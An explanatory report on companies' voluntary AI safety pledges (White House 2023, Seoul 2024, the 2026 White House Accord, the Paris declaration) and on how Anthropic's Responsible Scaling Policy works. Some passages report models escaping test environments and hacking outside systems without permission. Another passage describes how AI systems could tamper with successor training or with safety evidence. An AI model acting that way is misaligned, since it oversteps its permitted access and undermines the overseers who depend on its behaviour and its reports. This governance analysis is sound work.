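# Voluntary AI safety commitments by companies: what they cover, how they compare with law, and what outside funding can add

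## What a voluntary AI safety commitment is

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company about how it will build, test, secure or release its AI systems. No law requires the company to make the promise, and breaking the promise does not in itself carry a legal penalty. Such promises became a regular part of AI policy in 2023. Seven companies made commitments to the White House that July and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Governments, industry associations and the companies themselves have written many more since.

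Voluntary safety commitments matter most when they come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and operating a computer, whereas older AI systems did a single job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, but a firm that pays to use one of their models to answer customers' emails is not.

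Arguments about these promises center on what they cover, how they compare with binding regulation, and whether outside money, from foundations or groups of governments, can supply what they lack or even replace them. Binding regulation means rules that a public authority imposes whether or not a company agrees, with penalties for breach.

### The risks behind the promises

The promises deal mainly with severe risks, meaning harms that could kill very large numbers of people or do lasting damage to systems that whole societies rely on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls these risks "catastrophic" and gives as examples threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Companies' published policies focus mostly on three dangers.

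One risk is that a model might supply the scarce expertise needed to make a biological or chemical weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. It is hard to assess how far the remaining obstacles, such as getting the materials, still stop people. In 2024, 27 governments agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and gave help with building biological and chemical weapons as their example, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

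Cyberattack is the danger with the most evidence from real use. Models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and criminals and state-linked groups already use these models. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to patch the flaws, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

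Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, Anthropic describes AI systems that do much of the work inside an AI company and could therefore tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for a real loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. That judgment is less reassuring now. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's models had begun hacking outside systems, months after executives brushed aside internal warnings. Such hacking falls well short of a permanent loss of control, but it is the sort of behaviour the commitments are meant to catch.

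The companies' policies focus much less on many other harms from AI, including unlawful surveillance and sexual deepfakes. A company can keep all its promises about severe risks and still cause these other harms.

### Why one company's restraint may not be enough

Suppose two companies each have a new model that needs three more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other and the public is safer. If only one waits, it loses customers for three months, and the public gains little because the other company's half-tested model is already out. Each company does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both release.

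This is a collective action problem because all would gain if all showed restraint, but each gains by not doing so. Bengio and colleagues find the same pressure in the real market, where a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. The problem is made worse because much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are neither the company nor its customers, so it never fully appears in the company's accounts. Governments also make it worse by increasingly treating AI as a matter of national strategy, which sets up the same contest between countries.

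In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy with a much-changed version on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies the collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for the change. The current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

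This argument is logically hard to fault, but it is also convenient for the company that makes it, because it removes that company's most expensive promise. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the same competitive pressure will tend to erode voluntary commitments, because rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety.

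Companies can get around the problem without a law. Anthropic's voluntary policy includes some promises that take effect where the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A text that many companies sign together rests on a similar idea. But Anthropic also writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, possibly through national regulation.

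### Four kinds of commitment

What separates the kinds of voluntary commitment is mostly who else is involved besides the company.

A company can write a policy for itself, as Anthropic did with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it revised eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. A company's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks is generally called a safety framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

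A joint pledge is a single text signed by several companies, usually because a government has brought them together. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in South Korea that May, and others joined later. Among other things, they promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

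An industry body can organise a shared practice among companies without a government drafting it. In December 2024, for example, the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated safety pledges by 17 Chinese AI companies. The best-known Western body is the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share information about risks.

Last, a company can sign a code of practice, a detailed text that gives it a recognised way to show that it meets a legal duty. For example, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU's code, published in July 2025, as a "voluntary tool" to help companies comply with the AI Act.

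One kind of commitment often leads to another. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, so a joint pledge led to a series of company policies. California then passed a law, SB 53, with transparency requirements for those frameworks, so a document that a company first chose to write can become something close to a legal filing.

### From voluntary to binding

It helps to treat "voluntary" and "binding" as the two ends of a scale. Where an instrument falls on that scale depends on who may decline it, who interprets it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

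| Instrument | Who may decline it? | Who interprets it? | Who checks it? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | Any company; the one that wrote it can also rewrite it | The company | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Criticism |
| Joint pledge | Any company | Each signatory | Often nobody with a formal role | Criticism |
| Industry body's practice | Any company, though members may feel pressure to join in | The body and its members | Depends on the body | At most the body's own sanctions, such as expulsion |
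| EU code of practice | Any company, but the legal duty behind the code remains | The signatory, then the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | Loss of the easier route to showing compliance; penalties under the Act if the company has also broken the law |
| Binding regulation | No company within its scope | Regulators and courts | Regulators | Legal penalties |

At the top of the table, the company is the answer in nearly every column. Rost objects that companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Rost scored six arrangements for governing AI against six requirements from political theory, including accountability and the ability of affected people to contest decisions. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers failed four of the six requirements. The EU AI Act failed none but was rated "strained" on three. These are one analyst's ratings,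 as Rost notes, and another might rate the borderline cases differently. Rost also treats self-reporting as the only accountability mechanism, which is too strong for Anthropic's current policy. The company now aims to have independent outside parties review its risk reports, which changes the answer in the third column but not the fourth.

A joint pledge has more witnesses than a company's own promise, but often differs little otherwise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain that when a pledge carries no penalty, a company can decline to sign, sign and change nothing, carry out only part of the text, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. Often there is no arrangement for monitoring. Signing may then do some harm by giving the impression that the company is taking significant action. Wang and colleagues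 grant that voluntary measures also have advantages, because companies can try different approaches to the same goal and follow one text in countries with very different legal systems.

Strong language does not make a commitment more binding. President Trump described the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, as "morally binding". Basu describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". The auditing is a stronger provision for checking compliance than most joint pledges have offered. But a company that breaches a "morally binding" accord faces only criticism, at least until those laws appear.

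The European code is the most instructive case because it is optional but hard to ignore. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company may decline to sign and that a signatory may withdraw at any time, but the AI Act applies either way. A company that stays out of the code must show compliance by other means and report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission expects it to explain how those measures meet the Act's obligations, for instance by comparing them with the code line by line. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. By contrast, the AI Office has said it would treat signatories that could not implement everything straight after signing as acting in good faith.

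Companies can choose whether to sign the code and which chapters to sign. Meta does not appear on the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the text of the code in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

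### Who does the checking, and who pays

Besides brokering joint pledges and making laws, governments test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates frontier models before release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it evaluate new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

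A government institute can be quite near the voluntary end of the scale, because being part of government does not by itself give it power over companies. Rost points out that the British institute cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. It sees what companies agree to show it, and they can withdraw that agreement at any time.

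Independent evaluators work outside both government and the companies. One of the main ones is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR has also compared the companies' safety policies and, according to Rost, found no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability. A check by any outside body, public or private, is called a third-party assessment.

Evaluation costs money, and an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it evaluates has a conflict of interest. Funders are the remaining group of actors. Philanthropic funding comes as grants from foundations and private donors who expect no profit. Multilateral funding is money that several governments pool or coordinate, often through an international body. A grant gives neither kind of funder authority over a developer, and paying for a test does not oblige a company to accept it. The money can pay for evaluators'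 staff and computing power, and give them some independence from the companies they evaluate.

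## What the joint pledges ask of companies

The joint pledges companies have signed since 2023 overlap a good deal because later drafters borrowed from earlier texts. Taking them in date order makes it easier to see where a promise first appeared and when later pledges left it out.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments on 21 July 2023. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), each company promised to:

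1. test its AI systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts;
2. share information on managing risks with other companies, governments, academics and civil society;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in its systems;
5. develop ways for users to tell when content is AI-generated, such as watermarks;
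6. report publicly on what its systems can and can't do, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so the pledges include a separate promise to protect them.

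Some of these promises are much easier to break than others. Outsiders can see whether a company has a channel for reporting vulnerabilities or has published a report on a new model. It is hard to imagine an AI company breaking the eighth promise, to help with major problems, since nearly all of them already believed they were doing so. The seventh, to give priority to research on societal risks, sets no minimum, so a company with three researchers on the subject could say that it gives it priority.

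The testing promise matters most for severe risks, because it covers dangers in biology and cybersecurity. Its heading, "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", is stronger than the promise itself. The companies did not agree on which tests to run, what result would count as a failure, or what they would do after one. A company that tested a model, found that it could help someone build a weapon and released it anyway would have kept its promise to test. The promise on weights has a similar gap. It says weights should be released only "when intended and when security risks are considered", so a company may consider the risks and then publish the weights for anyone to download. Meta, one of the seven companies, continued to publish the weights of its Llama models.

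The fuller text behind the July announcement also had a narrow scope. Its promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released, so on the day of the announcement they did not cover any product the public could use.

In September, the White House announced commitments from Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Few of these companies were likely to build the most powerful model in the world, so the July scope would have committed them to almost nothing. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model at the time. This made the promises meaningful for smaller developers but still left out everything they had already released. The eight main promises stayed the same. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

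The Biden administration presented the commitments as temporary. It called them "an important bridge to government action" and said that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they set no date for the commitments to end if that never happened.

The administration also consulted 20 other governments and wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima Process, a project on AI rules that Japan led within the G7 group of rich democracies. In October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Much of it overlaps with the commitments, including outside testing, protection of model weights, public reporting and labels for AI-generated content. The G7 code is broader in that it asks developers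 to manage risks throughout a system's life and to publish their policies for doing so. It is also looser, since governments wrote it as guidance for developers in general rather than as a negotiated contract with a fixed list of signatories. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on how they follow the code through the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

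Unlike the 2023 commitments, those made at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024, set out when a company should stop. Of the 16 original signatories that the UK government lists, nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. They represent a much wider range of countries than the signatories in Washington the year before. Four more, including Nvidia, had joined by February 2025.

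The signatories began by affirming a list of "current best practices", the 2023 list with small changes. Some of the changes weaken it. For example, the companies' 2023 commitment to share information became a commitment "to work toward information sharing" in Seoul.

The new material deals with severe risks. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. A company can define a threshold by the model's abilities, called a capability threshold, or by an estimate of risk, the strength of its safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. It must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

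Suppose a company sets its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice serious help in making a known pathogen. The company assesses its model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and it tracks how close the model is to the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block questions about dangerous biology, and then assesses the remaining risk. If that risk is below the threshold, the company can go ahead. If no safeguards can bring it below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

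A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model when the required safeguards are not ready. It is the most demanding promise in any of the main joint pledges, and each step leading to a pause depends on the company's own judgment. The company chooses the risk threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government only "as appropriate". It also judges whether its safeguards have worked. If it finds that a model is about to cross the threshold, it can move the threshold, because the signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve", but it must publish its reasons. This requirement is a real deterrent, since the company would have to explain why a risk it called intolerable last year is tolerable now. But a company with a plausible explanation can change its threshold and still comply with the pledge's wording.

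The commitments also have a loophole in their scope, because they apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose best model is a year behind can argue that the safety provisions don't apply to it. A model covered at release could also drop out of scope as competitors overtake it, though it would be just as able to help a novice with a pathogen as before.

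The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. It is easy to check whether a company has published one, and not every signatory met the deadline. The provisions on openness are softer. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders could satisfy the clause by saying so.

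### Narrower promises, 2024 to early 2026

Several later pledges ask for less than the Seoul text, or ask for it on a smaller subject.

In September 2024 the Biden administration announced pledges on image-based sexual abuse, which includes sexual deepfakes and other intimate images made or shared without consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages, agreed to source their training data responsibly and to guard it against such material. All except Common Crawl also agreed to test their models repeatedly for such output and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate. The pledge to remove images is far more concrete than a pledge to prioritize research, but it can still be hard to verify because outsiders rarely see training data.

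In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China brought together 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, to make the Chinese industry commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models in tests, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. Nearly all of these promises also appear in the Western pledges. The main omission is the Seoul promise to hold back a model that the company cannot make safe. Zhipu made that promise separately when it signed the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek did not sign.

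At the Seoul summit, companies' main promise was to withhold dangerous models. Less than two years later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, part of the same series, the companies' pledges no longer addressed severe risks. International frontier developers and Indian companies promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both pledges are useful, and the second has some bearing on safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi.

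### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next pledge about severe risks started with Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identifies the other party as House Speaker Mike Johnson and reports that Zuckerberg sent round a draft before President Trump's lunch with technology executives on 29 September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

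Companies had a hand in writing the text, which is not unusual for such pledges, and this helps explain why it is mostly about how a company should organise its own oversight. Reports call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to future systems that are smarter than any human.

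Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Reports differ on which company Musk signed for. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, name xAI. By December the White House was listing SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The signatory had not changed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, explain that xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

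Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, according to Stan. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul text.

The Accord's four points, which it calls layers, appear almost in full in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. It does so during both training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
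2. **An internal team.** Staff with the necessary authority check that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

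The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices.

The clause on hacking is new and responds to recent incidents. Mascellino points out that three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their own test environments. In 2023 the companies promised mainly to guard against what people might do with a model, but they have now also taken responsibility for what a model might do by itself before its release.

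The audit is weak because each company decides what its own controls are meant to do. Under the wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether those controls "are operating as intended". If a company chose to monitor one in every hundred of its AI agents' sessions for signs of hacking, it would pass once an auditor confirmed that the system checked that many. The Accord does not oblige the auditor to assess whether one in a hundred is enough.

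The Accord also does not define a frontier model or set any thresholds. It does not commit a company to delay or withhold a model, whatever the auditor finds. The auditor's reports go to the board committee. The signatories do not promise to publish them, although they say the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology. The Accord has no penalty. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse over legislation.

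Reactions to the Accord were mixed. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told them that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing". Even Amodei, who had just signed, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

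The September text had no timetable. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, and agreed to some dates. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, citing the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

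These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't. But the dates apply only to setting up oversight, not to its results, and Stan observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards might answer the worry about audits of weak controls, but they are internal, so each company can write its own. Companies also have a deadline for building a monitoring team, but the "key areas" it must monitor still lack a complete definition, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of reporting by Semafor.

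### The Paris declaration and the Dumfries House Principles

A declaration from Paris, issued after the Accord but before its deadlines, took a different approach. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed with them: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, and the list was still open to new names.

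The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and create a public repository for such material. They also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight from those authorities and independent third-party evaluation.

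That last promise is unusual for a voluntary text because it refers to a public authority's standards, not only the companies' own. In a country with no standards for frontier models, it requires nothing of a company. It is also unclear what each signatory has promised. Governments, companies and nonprofits all signed as "we", and a promise to publish "our evaluations" means something quite different for Norway than for OpenAI. The declaration makes each party responsible according to its role but does not define most of the roles.

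Even so, the standard format would fix a real problem. Two companies can now test for the same danger in different ways and both report reassuring results, so a reader cannot tell which model is safer.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, set out principles for AI but are not a pledge. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then held confidential talks to produce the text. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), there are ten principles, including that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always be in control. Developers must also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

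The companies seem to have helped draft the principles without signing anything. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among "those who have contributed to the development of the Principles", but it has no list of signatories. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles and said that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", but he did not commit OpenAI to any particular action. The foundation writes that the aim is not "to prescribe a regulatory system" and describes the principles as a way to frame the values against which people might judge their choices. The text does not count as a joint pledge in the sense used here, because the companies do not seem to have adopted the principles and so cannot break them.

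### What companies have added and dropped

The three pledges below are the ones in which governments asked leading developers, as a group, to do something specific about severe risks.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 7, then 15, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| **Models covered** | July: stronger than any then released. September: stronger than the signatory's own best | General-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most advanced | "Frontier models", with no definition |
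| **Testing** | Internal and external tests before release | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| **Security** | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of unreleased weights | Controls to stop models from hacking; no specific promise on weights |
| **Disclosure** | Public reports on capabilities, limits and uses | A public safety framework and updates on how the company applies it | A roadmap for controls; audit reports go to the board |
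| **Outside checks** | Independent experts do part of the testing | External testing as a best practice; the company explains any other outside role | An auditor checks that controls work as intended |
| **Stopping rule** | None | No development or deployment if risks stay above the company's own threshold | None |
| **Deadline** | None; companies start "immediately" | Safety framework by February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
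| **Penalty** | None | None | None |

The pledges have improved most clearly on supervision inside the company. In 2023 the signatories did not say who in the company would be responsible for keeping the promises. In Seoul they agreed to assign roles and provide sufficient resources, and in 2026 they agreed to a dedicated team, an auditor and a board committee. A board member who has received an auditor's warning cannot easily claim later not to have known about the problem. Companies first promised tests shortly before release, and they now also promise monitoring during training. This matters more now that some models have caused trouble before release.

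The Seoul commitments included a stopping rule, but the Accord does not. The companies that signed both have not formally withdrawn the earlier promise, so in theory it still applies to all six, including Nvidia. But the government gathered the leading developers and got a new text without a stopping rule, which signals that it no longer expects one. The omission is more striking because companies do sometimes stop. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch. The Accord would have allowed OpenAI to release it.

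Companies also promise less public disclosure under the Accord than under earlier pledges. The 2023 signatories promised public reports on their systems' abilities and limits, and the Seoul signatories promised a public safety framework. The Accord's signatories promise the public only a roadmap. The Accord also omits earlier promises on watermarks, bias and privacy, which makes it more focused on severe risks but leaves people who suffer other harms from AI with fewer commitments to cite.

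An explicit commitment to test models before release is also missing. But the Trump administration has a separate voluntary scheme for this that gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in a draft, PPC Land reports. The framework for those reviews is secret, a decision one expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called "baffling".

The signatories have changed along with the promises. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts in the table and the Paris declaration. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but were not among the first signatories in Paris. Microsoft signed the Paris declaration but not the Accord. No Chinese company signed either text in 2026. A developer that wants to know what its competitors have promised must therefore check several lists, and for some pairs of competitors, the most recent pledge both have signed is the one from Seoul.

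## How a company's own safety framework works

In Seoul the signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to act on them, but each company works out the details in its own safety framework. Most frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model reaches this threshold, then we will have these safeguards in place". Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. According to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. GovAI puts the number of companies that followed at 11.

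An if-then commitment lets a company put off an expensive safeguard until there is a reason for it. It also makes agreement easier, because someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever help a terrorist grow a virus gives up nothing by promising strong safeguards for when one can.

### One commitment, step by step

Biological weapons are a good example because Anthropic has applied most of the steps to this risk. The company's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and treats chemical and biological weapons together.

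The company first names the risk. Anthropic's commitment here covers weapons that could do catastrophic damage, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone poison one person, though the company has other rules for that.

Next it sets capability thresholds, in this case two. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. The higher one concerns new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities. The team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world to design and spread a new pathogen. A model crosses this threshold if it can take the specialist's place.

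"Normally" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each new model with last year's models, every release could look like a small step and none would ever cross the threshold.

The company then has to test the model, which has turned out to be the hardest part. Anthropic found that its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

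When Anthropic can't tell whether a model has passed a threshold, it puts the matching safeguards in place anyway, as it did for the lower weapons threshold in May 2025. This is sensible, but it makes the commitment's trigger a matter of judgment. Anthropic now writes that it can't give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

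The matching safeguards are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous biology. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways to trick a model past its safeguards) and guards its model weights against theft. For the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and it will tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a new weapon.

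Alongside these promises, Anthropic recommends what every frontier developer should achieve. At the higher threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. This would probably require level 4 security on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level GovAI describes as protection against theft by states. Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard continuously at the lower threshold. It makes no such statement about the higher threshold, where the danger is greater, so the gap between its own plan and its recommendation is widest there.

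Anthropic's experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the model can go ahead. After approving the assessment, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. At least 200 employees see the full assessment, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

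The remaining step covers what the company does if the safeguards aren't ready. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm unless the company's measures would keep the risks acceptable.

The current policy has no such general rule. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

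- It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

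In these clauses, "highly capable" means that a model has reached the threshold for automating AI research. Weapons capabilities don't count, so a model that could design a new pathogen but couldn't do the work of Anthropic's researchers would trigger neither promise. In other cases, the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision open.

### From levels to reports

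The first version of the policy was much more mechanical. Each AI Safety Level was a set of safeguards, and more capable models needed a higher level. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank, because it was hard to say in 2023 what models several generations away would need. It hoped that by the time it reached those levels, governments would be helping with the parts that no single company could do.

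Anthropic loosened the design in later versions. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In version 2.1, it dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each level before building models at the level below. In version 2.2, released the same month it first activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people ASL-3 security had to stop.

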